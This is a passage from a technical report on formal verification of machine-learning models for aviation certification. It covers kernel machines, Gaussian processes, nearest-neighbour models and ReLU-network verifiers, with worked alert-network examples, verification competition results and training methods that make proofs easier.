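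Recognising ten digits takes 45 two-class machines, one for each pair of digits, which vote on the answer. SAVer computes the fewest and most votes each digit could get. These bounds ignore which votes can occur together, so the method can fail even when the result for every machine is exact. A two-class model like the alert needs only one machine, so it avoids this problem.

### Closing the gap between proved and disproved

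*Abstract Interpretation-Based Feature Importance for SVMs* (Pal, Ranzato and colleagues, 2022) extended SAVer with a search for counterexamples. The affine form shows which way each input pushes the score, so the search first tries the corner of the box that looks most likely to flip the decision. If that fails, it can halve the box along the most influential input and try again.

Their data described people and communities, and they checked whether a decision stayed the same when some numerical inputs shifted by up to 0.05 or when a sensitive attribute, such as gender, changed. The table gives the share of test cases that SAVer proved, followed by the share for which the search found no counterexample when run without cutting any boxes. The true share of cases where the decision stays the same lies between the two.

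| Data set | Linear | Polynomial | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime by community | 29.6–58.4% | 39.1–72.9% | 91.0–92.5% |
| Patient mortality | 95.5–99.6% | 0.02–98.7% | 29.4–97.4% |
| Reoffending | 94.9% | 0.09–71.4% | 89.3–93.0% |
| Credit | 81.5% | 10.0–76.0% | 0.0–84.0% |
| Income | 91.6% | 0.03–89.5% | 92.2–95.4% |

For the Gaussian kernel, the method nearly settled the question on three data sets but proved nothing on the credit data, so an applicant can't tell from the kernel alone whether the proof will succeed. On the crime data, Pal and colleagues also found that the proved share fell as they tuned the kernel's settings for accuracy. The wide range for the linear kernel on the crime data must come from the tools, because an exact check of a linear score only has to try each value of the changed attribute.

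The affine form also ranks the inputs quickly, since the coefficient of each ε shows how strongly that input moves the score. For the Gaussian model on the reoffending data, the ranking took 0.27 seconds, compared with more than three hours for a common method that shuffles each input and measures the loss of accuracy. But the ranking ignores the accumulated error term, so, like a SHAP ranking, it cannot replace a proof.

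Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, obtain better bounds by rewriting the machine as a small neural network. For a Gaussian kernel, one layer squares the differences between the input and the support vectors, and the next applies the exponential. Their program, SDVer, replaces the constraints linking the layers with weighted penalties for violating them. For any choice of weights, the lowest penalized score is a valid lower bound on the true minimum. SDVer adjusts the weights to raise this bound and stops once it is positive.

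In a comparison on four two-class image models, with 100 test images for each, SDVer and SAVer proved the same share of images robust with linear kernels. SDVer did as well or slightly better with polynomial kernels and clearly better with the Gaussian kernel. So some of SAVer's failures came from loose bounds, not fragile models. SDVer was no faster, though, and it handles only two classes.

### Gaussian processes and nearest neighbours

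A Gaussian process returns a predicted value and a standard deviation. The prediction is a weighted sum of kernel values, as in a support vector machine, but the sum normally includes a term for every training example. The same bounds apply to this longer sum.

Suppose a Gaussian process with γ = 0.1 is trained on two noise-free examples, a score of +1 at (1, 8) and −1 at (5, 3). Its lowest prediction over the alert rectangle is 0.449, at d = 2 and v = 6, so an engineer can prove that the prediction is positive throughout the rectangle. But the standard deviation at that corner is 0.78, so the model gives only a 72 per cent chance that the true score there is above zero. A support vector machine's score does not include this measure of uncertainty.

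A system could use the standard deviation as a monitor and switch to a backup whenever it exceeds a limit. Because the standard deviation has an explicit formula, an engineer can also try to prove where in the operational design domain the switch will happen. This takes a lot of computation on large datasets, because the formula combines every pair of training examples, and 10,000 examples give a hundred million products. The standard deviation is also not independent evidence, because once the kernel's settings are fixed, it depends on where the training examples lie and not on their recorded outputs. Mislabelling an example therefore doesn't change it. An authority would want to know why the chosen kernel suits the real function.

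A nearest-neighbour model that stores the two examples above, with (1, 8) labelled "alert" and the other "no alert", alerts whenever the input is closer to (1, 8), that is, when 10v − 8d > 31. The left side is at least 44 in the rectangle, so the requirement holds. Checking a one-neighbour model stays practical with thousands of stored examples. A mislabelled example in the rectangle makes the model fail in the region around it, but a vote among three neighbours would usually fix this. A large distance to the nearest stored example suggests that an input is unfamiliar, but the distance isn't a probability of error.

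### Why few applicants choose them

Little research exists on verifying kernel models. Urban and Miné found in 2021 that the large majority of formal methods for machine learning dealt with trained neural networks, and in 2023 Liu and colleagues still used SAVer as their state-of-the-art baseline.

Kernel models also seem rare in certification projects. The FAA's cruise altitude adviser and the prototype collision avoidance systems use neural networks. Low accuracy is enough to explain this for camera functions. A Gaussian kernel compares two images pixel by pixel, so shifting a runway twenty pixels to the left makes it look like a different object. Even on centred pictures of clothing, Ranzato and Zanella cite an accuracy of 89.7 per cent for Gaussian support vector machines.

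For functions with a few measured inputs, a kernel model's size is probably a bigger obstacle than its accuracy. Engineers choose a network's size before training, but the number of support vectors depends on the training data and tends to grow with it. The aircraft's computer has to evaluate the kernel for every support vector to produce each output, and each support vector also loosens the bounds in a term-by-term proof. A developer with millions of training examples therefore has good reason to prefer a network, however hard it is to verify.

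Difficulty of proof is a weaker explanation, because a linear kernel allows the easiest proof of any model discussed so far, and a Gaussian model with two inputs and a few dozen support vectors should be provable by repeatedly dividing the input rectangle. The experiments with SAVer and SDVer used images and records about people, but proofs would be easiest for a function that takes only a few sensor readings. An applicant with such a function could probably prove more than the published percentages suggest, but would also have to convince the authority that a little-used verification tool is sound.

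## Neural networks: proving properties of the trained weights

Neural networks have many verification tools, unlike kernel machines, and an annual competition compares the best of them. How well these tools work depends on the network, and even more on how much of the input space the requirement covers. A network with two units, or neurons, is enough to show how the tools work.

### An alert network with two neurons

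Suppose training has produced this network for the alert model:

s = relu(v − d) − relu(v − d − 6) − 1

Here relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The score s depends only on the difference v − d. When the difference is below 0, both neurons are off (they output 0) and s is −1. Between 0 and 6, only the first neuron is on, so s = v − d − 1. Above 6, both are on, the two terms partly cancel, and s is 5. The surface has three flat pieces that meet at two creases. Every ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at creases, because a weighted sum of linear functions is linear and a ReLU only adds a bend where its input crosses zero.

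The requirement is that s is positive for every d from 0 to 2 and every v from 6 to 10. In that rectangle, v − d runs from 4 to 10, so the first neuron's input is always positive and the neuron is stable. The second neuron's input runs from −2 to 4, so the neuron is unstable, meaning it is on for some inputs in the rectangle and off for others.

The simplest proof attempt bounds each neuron's output separately. The first neuron outputs between 4 and 10 and the second between 0 and 4, so s is at least 4 − 4 − 1 = −1. This bound is too low to settle the question because it combines the first neuron's output at v − d = 4 with the second's at v − d = 10, and v − d cannot equal both at once.

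A straight line does better. For inputs z from −2 to 4, relu(z) never rises above the line joining its values at the two ends, which is ⅔(z + 2). With z = v − d − 6, the second neuron's output is at most ⅔(v − d − 4), so

s ≥ (v − d) − ⅔(v − d − 4) − 1 = ⅓(v − d) + 5/3.

The right-hand side is smallest at v − d = 4, where it equals 3. The requirement holds.

Splitting the unstable neuron into its two cases gives the exact minimum of s. If the neuron is off, s = v − d − 1, which is at least 3. If it is on, s is 5. The minimum is therefore 3, which the linear bound happened to match.

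Interval and linear bounds are often too loose to prove a requirement. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small network that takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂). Interval bounds allow an output of up to 3 and the linear bound up to 2.5, so neither would prove a requirement that the output never exceed 2.2. Here the proof needs to split on which input is larger. When x₁ is larger the output is 2x₁, and otherwise it is x₁ + x₂, so it never exceeds 2.

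### Why unstable neurons set the cost

An exact proof can require up to 2ᵏ cases, where k is the number of unstable neurons, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much computation the proof needs. The same network can have different unstable neurons for different requirements. If d stays within 0.1 of 1 and v within 0.1 of 8, then v − d stays between 6.8 and 7.2, both neurons are on, and one calculation shows that the score is always 5. Over the full range of d and v, both neurons are unstable.

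An engineer can also make the network harder to verify without changing any output. For every input, v − d equals 7 + relu(v − d − 7) − relu(7 − v + d). Writing the difference this way adds two neurons that both switch inside the alert rectangle, so there are eight on-off patterns to consider instead of two, although only three can occur. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, systematically turns stable neurons into unstable ones in existing test networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes its purpose as producing harder problems for verifiers. In that year's competition, the two best tools still solved all 120 problems in a set that mixed original and altered networks, and the fifth-place tool solved 94.

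### Satisfiability solving: Reluplex and Marabou

Katz and colleagues' Reluplex, the earliest of the well-known tools, searches for an input that violates the requirement. If the search covers every possibility and finds no such input, the requirement holds.

For the alert network, the solver looks for a d and a v in the rectangle, and a value y for the second neuron's output, that make the score (v − d) − y − 1 at most 0. At first it ignores the rule that y must equal relu(v − d − 6), which leaves a linear problem. It might propose d = 2, v = 6 and y = 3, which gives a score of 0. But the neuron's input is then −2, so y should be 0. Correcting y raises the score to 3, so the point is no longer a violation and the solver must adjust something else. When such repairs keep failing, it splits the neuron into its two states. In the off state y is 0, and a violation would need v − d ≤ 1, which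 is impossible in the rectangle. In the on state the score is always 5. Neither state contains a violation, so the proof is complete.

Postponing the split made Reluplex practical because many neurons never need one. The second version of its successor, Marabou, turns part of the search into continuous optimisation by adding up how far each neuron is from obeying its ReLU rule and trying to reduce the total to zero (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). NeuralSAT borrows another idea from solvers for logical formulas. When it finds a contradictory combination of neuron states, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it.

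These methods are sound, and they are complete for ReLU networks, because in the worst case they try every combination of states.

### Mixed-integer programming

The same question can go to a general-purpose optimiser, as it can for tree ensembles. Each unstable neuron gets a variable δ that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If the neuron's input z lies between −2 and 4, four linear constraints describe its output y:

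y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 4δ, y ≤ z + 2(1 − δ).

The constraints force y to be 0 when δ = 0 and to equal z when δ = 1. The optimiser then minimises v − d − y − 1 and returns 3. Like satisfiability solving, this method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

Optimisers start by letting δ take fractional values. Combining the last two constraints then gives y ≤ ⅔(z + 2), the same line as before, so the alert requirement is proved before the optimiser has to branch. This proof depends on knowing that z lies between −2 and 4. If the engineer knew only that z lay between −10 and 10, the line would be ½(z + 10), the lowest score would be −1, and the optimiser would have to try both values of δ. Tight limits on every neuron's input are therefore as important as a good optimiser.

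### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation analyzes a network one layer at a time, computing a simple shape that contains every value the layer can produce. Intervals are the least precise shape. Zonotopes are more precise and resemble the affine forms that SAVer uses for kernel machines, except that each unstable neuron gets its own error symbol.

For the alert rectangle, d = 1 + ε₁ and v = 8 + 2ε₂, where each ε lies between −1 and 1. The difference v − d is then exactly 7 − ε₁ + 2ε₂. A zonotope cannot follow the bend in the unstable neuron, so it covers the bend with a sloping band whose width goes into a new symbol:

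relu(v − d − 6) = 4/3 − ⅔ε₁ + 4/3 ε₂ + ⅔ε₃.

Subtracting gives s = 14/3 − ⅓ε₁ + ⅔ε₂ − ⅔ε₃, which lies between 3 and 6.33. The lower limit proves the requirement. The upper limit is too high, since the true maximum is 5.

A single pass like this is sound but incomplete. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the leading tools as giving up completeness to handle large networks. Other tools recover completeness by refining the result. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the inputs or the neurons when its zonotopes are too loose, and given enough time it always reaches an answer on ReLU networks (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). nnenum starts with coarse zonotopes and switches where necessary to exact sets, which take more computation.

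### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The linear bound that proved the alert requirement is the basic step of a method called CROWN. It works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with a straight line above or below it, until it has a limit on the score in terms of d and v. Errors grow more slowly than with intervals because the formula still reflects that both neurons depend on the same inputs.

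Suppose a second requirement is that s must not exceed 5.5 anywhere in the rectangle. CROWN now needs a line below the unstable neuron, and any line λ(v − d − 6) with λ between 0 and 1 is valid. The upper limit it computes for s is 9 with λ = 0, 7 with λ = ½, and 5 with λ = 1, which proves the requirement. An extension, α-CROWN, adjusts all such slopes together by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights.

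When the best slopes are not enough, the verifier branches:

1. It computes a bound for the whole region. If the bound satisfies the requirement, the proof is finished.
2. It searches for a counterexample, usually by following the gradient of the score from many starting points. If it finds one, the requirement is false.
3. Otherwise it picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into the "on" case and the "off" case. For networks with few inputs it may cut the input region in half instead.
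4. It computes bounds for both parts, drops any part that satisfies the requirement, and splits the rest again.

Each split adds a condition that the bound should use. In the "off" case of the alert network, s = v − d − 1. Over the whole rectangle this could be as high as 9, but only where v − d = 10, and there the neuron is on. Solving a linear program would account for this, but solving one for every case is slow. β-CROWN instead adds a penalty term, β(6 − (v − d)), to s. This term is never negative while the neuron is off, so the sum is a valid upper limit on s for any β ≥ 0. With β = 1, the sum is exactly 5.

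All of this is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do well. The verification tool α,β-CROWN evaluates thousands of cases at once and has won every International Verification of Neural Networks Competition since 2021. For small networks, it also uses mixed-integer programming.

| Method | Tools | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solving | Reluplex, Marabou, NeuralSAT | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks |
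| Mixed-integer programming | General optimisers | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks |
| One pass of intervals or zonotopes | Part of CORA, PyRAT and nnenum | Yes | No |
| Bound propagation alone | CROWN, α-CROWN | Yes | No |
| Bounds plus splitting | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, nnenum | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks |
| Sampling and optimisation | SobolBox | No | No |

The last row shows that some tools described as verification tools do not produce proofs. SobolBox evaluates the network at many points, searches around the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a requirement as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. Another tool, NNV, has an option that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. An applicant who relied on either would be submitting a form of test evidence.

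### What the tools solved in 2026

The competition organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 if it reaches no conclusion, and −150 for a wrong answer.

The main track of the 2026 edition had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A new tool called vibecheck solved 92 per cent, PyRAT 79 per cent and NeuralSAT 78 per cent. α,β-CROWN also came first in 2025, when the main track was smaller, with 2,575 problems solved.

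The table shows a selection of the test sets. Where the limit varied between problems, it gives the average.

| Test set | Inputs | Weights | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
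| VGG-16 (photographs) | 150,528 | 138 million | 20 min | 18 of 18 |
| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Binary networks, traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 min | 36 of 45 |

Network size predicts little here about whether the tool can solve a problem. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet the tool solved every VGG-16 problem and failed on more than a third of the vision transformer problems. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, so few neurons can have been unstable in them.

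The sentence classifiers, which have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, make up nearly a third of the problems and raise the overall figure. Without them, it falls from 94 to 91 per cent. But the figure also understates how well the tools would do on a random sample of images, because the α,β-CROWN team, which built the CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and vision transformer sets, first removed the images for which a simple bound was enough.

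The developers configure their own tools, so the results also show what specialists achieve. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple, a deliberately plain program that looks for a counterexample, tries bound propagation once and then stops. It solved 46 per cent of the problems. An applicant's engineers would probably do better than that but might not match the winners.

### Where the tools still fail

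Of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved, 206 were about networks that classify images or detect objects in them. Vision transformers accounted for 77 of these. A transformer compares parts of its input by multiplying them and passing the results through a smooth function called softmax. A verifier can split a ReLU into two linear cases, but no finite number of splits makes softmax linear.

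Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But Ladner and colleagues point out that this set may fail to expose an unsound tool, because its designers had removed nearly all images with a known counterexample. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

The traffic sign networks use only +1 and −1 as weights, which suits cheap hardware. Each neuron outputs the sign of its input, so its output jumps between values rather than changing continuously. Three tools found counterexamples for these networks, but no tool proved any property.

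Verifiers also left some cases unsettled for networks trained to be provably robust. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six of these image classifiers, using 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5 per cent of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer, and 14 per cent did for the worst network. He then chose 60 problems, from easy to very hard, for the competition, and the winner solved 38. If an applicant's safety argument needed every case settled, a 5 per cent failure rate would leave 500 images unresolved per network.

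Tools built on sound methods still give wrong answers, which is more awkward for certification. In 2026, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and nnenum gave 58. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a test set whose designers had hidden counterexamples where ordinary searches miss them. The organisers' totals don't separate false proofs from false alarms, though only a false proof could help an unsafe model get approved. Another test set uses networks built from logical formulas with known answers, so any mistake shows up. These networks are built much like the ones used to prove that the verification problem is NP-complete. Some errors are programming bugs and others come from rounding.

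### Chosen points and whole domains

Most of the image problems concern local robustness, so each proof covers only a small box around one image. For an 8-bit colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with changes of at most one level in each colour value, the box contains about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ of the roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size. Proofs for 200 test images cover 200 such boxes.

The alert requirement covers every distance and closing speed in a region that an engineer chose for its physical meaning. Properties of this kind can cover the whole operational design domain. In the competition set cersyve, networks mark which states of a controlled system are safe. The property to prove, over the entire bounded state space, is that marked states obey the safety limits and that a system starting in a marked state stays in marked states. The systems have two to six state variables, and α,β-CROWN solved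 all 12 problems. It also solved all 80 problems about the stability of a simulated drone's controller, which has six inputs.

A network with few inputs is easier to verify for two reasons. Verifiers can split the input region into smaller pieces, which is infeasible with thousands of pixels. Engineers can also define the region with a formula, such as "distance from 0 to 2". Nobody has such a formula for images of runways, and a property over every possible pixel array would mostly be about noise.

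Some researchers get around this by generating the images from a few variables. One set of competition problems uses a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its designers put a second network in front of the controller to generate each image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for other variation in the scene. The combined network has only these four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. The proofs cover every position and heading in the stated ranges, but only for images that the generator can produce. Testing is still needed to show whether real camera images resemble them closely enough.

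Domain-wide robustness, which requires any two similar inputs in the domain to receive the same decision, is harder still. No useful classifier can satisfy this literally, because every classifier has a decision boundary. The alert network's boundary is at v − d = 1, where an error of 0.01 in v can turn an alert off. Researchers therefore exempt inputs on which the network has low confidence. The adjusted property is easy to prove for the alert network. If d and v each move by at most 0.1, v − d changes by at most 0.2, and so does the score. Any alert in the domain with a score above 0.2 therefore stays on under such changes. This is close to what EASA's LM-12 calls for on sensor noise.

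For larger networks, the verifier has to follow two inputs through the network at once. Athavale and colleagues report that earlier tools for this property handled at most tens of neurons, while tools for local robustness handle thousands. Their program, TwoSafe, handled networks with up to 500 ReLU neurons and up to 561 inputs. It uses a third zonotope to track the difference between the two runs, which gives tighter bounds than subtracting one run's range from the other's. They also weakened the property to require the same decision for two similar inputs only if the network is confident about both, which they consider reasonable where a person reviews low-confidence cases.

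### What the formula leaves out

A proof covers only what the formula states. The alert network provably alerts throughout the rectangle, but the requirement starts at a closing speed of 6. An object 0.2 away and closing at 1.1 gets a score of −0.1, so the network does not alert even though the object is very near. An engineer who wanted this case covered would have to write another requirement, which this network would fail. The formula also refers to measured values. If a faulty sensor reports a distance of 9 when the true distance is 1, the input lies outside the rectangle, so the proof does not guarantee an alert.

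Competition properties have similar gaps. In the set based on an object detector, a property holds if at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the original object after the pixels change. A network could satisfy the property while also reporting several objects that aren't there.

Until 2026, the competition's standard format, VNN-LIB, could not express properties that compare two runs of a network or two different networks, such as that a higher closing speed never lowers the score. Engineers had to build the comparison into the network itself. The new version can express these properties directly, and PyRAT, α,β-CROWN and several other tools solved problems written in it.

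### Larger networks, and verifiers written by AI

The memory of a single graphics processor often limits the size of network that bound propagation can handle. One layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone, before the verifier stores any bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin borrowed two techniques from the training of large models to split the work between two processors. Splitting both the weights and the bound calculations halved peak memory, but forced the program to use interval bounds in places. On a six-layer network, the resulting bounds were still sound but were off by more than 700, which made them useless for a proof. Splitting only the weights gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. This version completed a proof for one of the large CIFAR-100 networks. They found that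 once the verifier starts branching, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights, so larger networks will need another way to store the slopes.

Language models add a difficulty that more memory cannot solve, because the set of all prompts does not fit within a small range of input values. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a sound verifier that only observes the model's outputs may have to try every one. A proof over all inputs is realistic only when a compact rule defines the inputs, such as a pattern that every permitted message must follow.

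AI systems have started to write verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with the Opus 4.8 model. The program combines zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and slope optimisation with its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. It beat tools that research groups had developed for years and gave no wrong answers in the main track.

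Cheap verifiers let an applicant check the results of two independent programs against each other. An authority would still need grounds to trust either program, and a good competition score provides only some. It would help more if each tool had to output its proof in a form that a separate, much simpler program can check, which is a long-term goal of the competition's organisers. The proof for the alert network would need only two entries, one for each state of the unstable neuron, with a short calculation showing that the score is at least 3 in one state and exactly 5 in the other. A proof that needed a million splits would need about a million entries, but each would be just as simple to check.

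## Neural network designs that make proofs easier

Interval bounds could not prove that the alert network, s = relu(v − d) − relu(v − d − 6) − 1, alerts throughout the rectangle. The following network gives the same output for every input:

s = 5 − relu(6 − relu(v − d))

Here the second neuron takes its input from the first. Over the rectangle, v − d runs from 4 to 10, and so does the first neuron's output. The second neuron's input then runs from −4 to 2, its output from 0 to 2, and s from 3 to 5. Interval analysis, the simplest method available, therefore gives the true minimum and maximum of s. It loses precision when it combines neurons that depend on the same input, which doesn't happen here because each layer has only one neuron.

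Networks with thousands of neurons are too large to rewrite by hand, but engineers can choose an architecture or training method that tends to make proofs easier, or one that guarantees a property before training starts. These choices usually reduce accuracy somewhat.

### Size, depth and activation

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the practical limit for verification at a few million neurons, but the total matters less than the number of unstable neurons, which the verifier may need to split into separate cases. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which need splitting, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it.

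A larger network can perform better and still be harder to verify. Xiao and colleagues trained a small and a large network to recognise handwritten digits even when every pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under a strong attack, the large network classified 93.25 per cent of the digits correctly and the small one 92.05 per cent. With two minutes per digit, an exact verifier proved 80.68 per cent of the small network's decisions robust but only 59.60 per cent of the large network's.

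Depth alone does little to make verification harder if the layers are narrow enough. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification takes polynomial time for ReLU networks with one neuron per layer, however deep they are. The rewritten alert network has one neuron per layer. This advantage is lost as layers widen, at least for a network that runs repeatedly on its own output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that such a network can carry out any computation with only four neurons per layer.

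The activation function determines how much a verifier gains from splitting a case in two. Splitting a ReLU gives two linear cases, but a smooth S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is still curved after the split, so the verifier has to enclose the curve between two straight lines. Halving the range of z shrinks the gap between the lines to about a quarter, so a requirement that holds by a wide margin may need only a few splits, while one that barely holds may need an impractical number. Exact verification is harder in theory for many smooth activations than for ReLU, but *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that a robust version of the problem is only NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks.

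Max-pooling, common in image networks, keeps the largest of a small group of values. Because max(a, b) = b + relu(a − b), a pool of four values adds three ReLUs to the proof, and these are usually unstable unless the same input is always the largest. Averaging the four values is linear and adds no ReLUs.

### Training for stable neurons

Xiao and colleagues change the training so that fewer neurons are unstable. For each neuron, the program computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u on its input over the box around a training example. The neuron is stable if l and u have the same sign, which makes their product positive. Training then adds a penalty for each neuron:

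−tanh(1 + u·l)

The penalty is close to −1 for a clearly stable neuron and +1 for a clearly unstable one. In the original alert network, the limits are 4 and 10 for the first neuron and −2 and 4 for the second, so their penalties are about −1 and +1 respectively. The penalty changes fastest where u·l = −1, so it most affects neurons that are only slightly unstable.

They also used simpler measures, starting from a network already trained on inputs altered to cause errors (adversarial training). The table shows what each measure added for images of digits whose pixels could change by up to 0.1.

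| Training | Accuracy | Decisions proved | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on the size of the weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| + weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| + neurons that rarely switch removed | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

The first row covers only 100 digits and allows an hour for each, while the others allow two minutes. Most of the speed-up came from the penalty on weights, which drives many of them to zero and gives the verifier fewer variables. Removing a neuron that rarely switches changes the network's output for some inputs, so the applicant has to prove the properties of the reduced network and install that version.

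The accuracy loss was less than half a percentage point on digits and much larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. With changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value, the stability penalty raised the proved share from 7.09 to 20.27 per cent and lowered accuracy from 50.69 to 40.45 per cent. Accuracy under attack also fell, from 31.28 to 26.78 per cent. The network trained with the penalty was probably less robust, but the verifier could finish more proofs.

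### Training on worst-case bounds

Interval bound training computes the loss from bounds, an approach researchers call "certified training". *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) sets out the calculation for each training example.

1. Draw a box around the example, with centre m equal to the example and half-width r equal to the largest allowed change ε.
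2. At a linear layer with weights W and constants b, replace m with Wm + b and r with |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights.
3. At a ReLU layer, apply relu to the lower limit m − r and the upper limit m + r, and recompute the centre and half-width.
4. At the output, find the smallest lead that the correct class could have over each other class.
5. Compute the usual loss from these smallest leads and adjust the weights to reduce it.

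For the original alert network, with the alert rectangle as the box, the score at the centre is 5. The ordinary loss there is ln(1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.007, so ordinary training has almost nothing left to improve. The interval lower bound on the score is −1, which gives a loss of ln(1 + e) ≈ 1.31. Training can reduce this second loss by changing the second neuron's output weight from −1 to −½. The lower bound becomes 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, which proves the requirement, and the network still alerts exactly when v − d is above 1.

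Training on the full box from the start is unstable, so developers enlarge ε gradually and mix the worst-case loss with the ordinary one. Newer methods also use attacks. SABR computes bounds over a smaller box near the strongest attack it can find, and MTL-IBP averages the worst-case loss and the loss on an attacked input, with weights. These losses can be lower than the true worst case, but this does not weaken the evidence, because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

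Interval bounds make the best training targets, even though tighter bounds exist. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier research that attributes this to tighter bounds making the loss discontinuous and hard to minimise.

Melis and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same seven-layer architecture. The first network in each pair received only adversarial training. The second was trained to imitate the first on attacked inputs while also reducing the worst-case interval loss. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran on ten images for each first network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image, and did not prove robustness for any of them.

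| Data, largest change | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Decisions proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | Adversarial | 99.47% | 98.97% | None of 10 |
| | With intervals | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | None of 10 |
| | With intervals | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | None of 10 |
| | With intervals | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

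The networks in each pair share an architecture, so the whole difference comes from their weights. An applicant who describes only the layers and their widths, as EASA's LM-01 asks, therefore gives little indication of whether a proof is feasible. The second network in each pair is also less accurate, by up to 20 points, so an applicant may have to choose between a network that is probably better and one whose behaviour is easier to prove.

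### What interval analysis cannot prove

Some of the lost accuracy may be unavoidable. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that interval arithmetic fails on a problem with just three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 belong to the negative class and 0 to the positive class. The ideal classifier labels points between −1 and 1 positive and points beyond them negative.

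One such classifier is 1 − relu(x) − relu(−x). When x lies between −a and a, each neuron outputs between 0 and a, so the interval lower bound is 1 − 2a, while the true minimum is 1 − a. The output is positive for every a below 1, but interval bounds prove this only for a below ½.

A different network can do better, but no ReLU network can close the gap completely. An ideal classifier's output must cross 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network has the same output at two points, the bounds computed for some interval strictly between them include that output. Here the bounds include 0, so the proof fails for some a below 1, whatever the network's size.

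This limit concerns boxes that reach the boundary. Mirman and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that interval-provable networks can approximate any continuous function, so a suitable network could pass for a = 0.99. Networks with one hidden layer are more restricted. Suppose points 2 apart alternate between classes, and the proof must cover a distance α around each. With at least 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), which is nine for α = 0.5, intervals cannot prove robustness for any one-layer network, even though robust one-layer networks always exist.

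Mirman and colleagues think their results explain why even the best network trained for provable robustness, by any method, had at the time been proved robust on only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, when ordinary networks classified over 95 per cent correctly. This seems too strong, because photographs of different objects are usually much further apart than the boxes in these tests are wide, so the theorem about boxes that touch the boundary need not apply.

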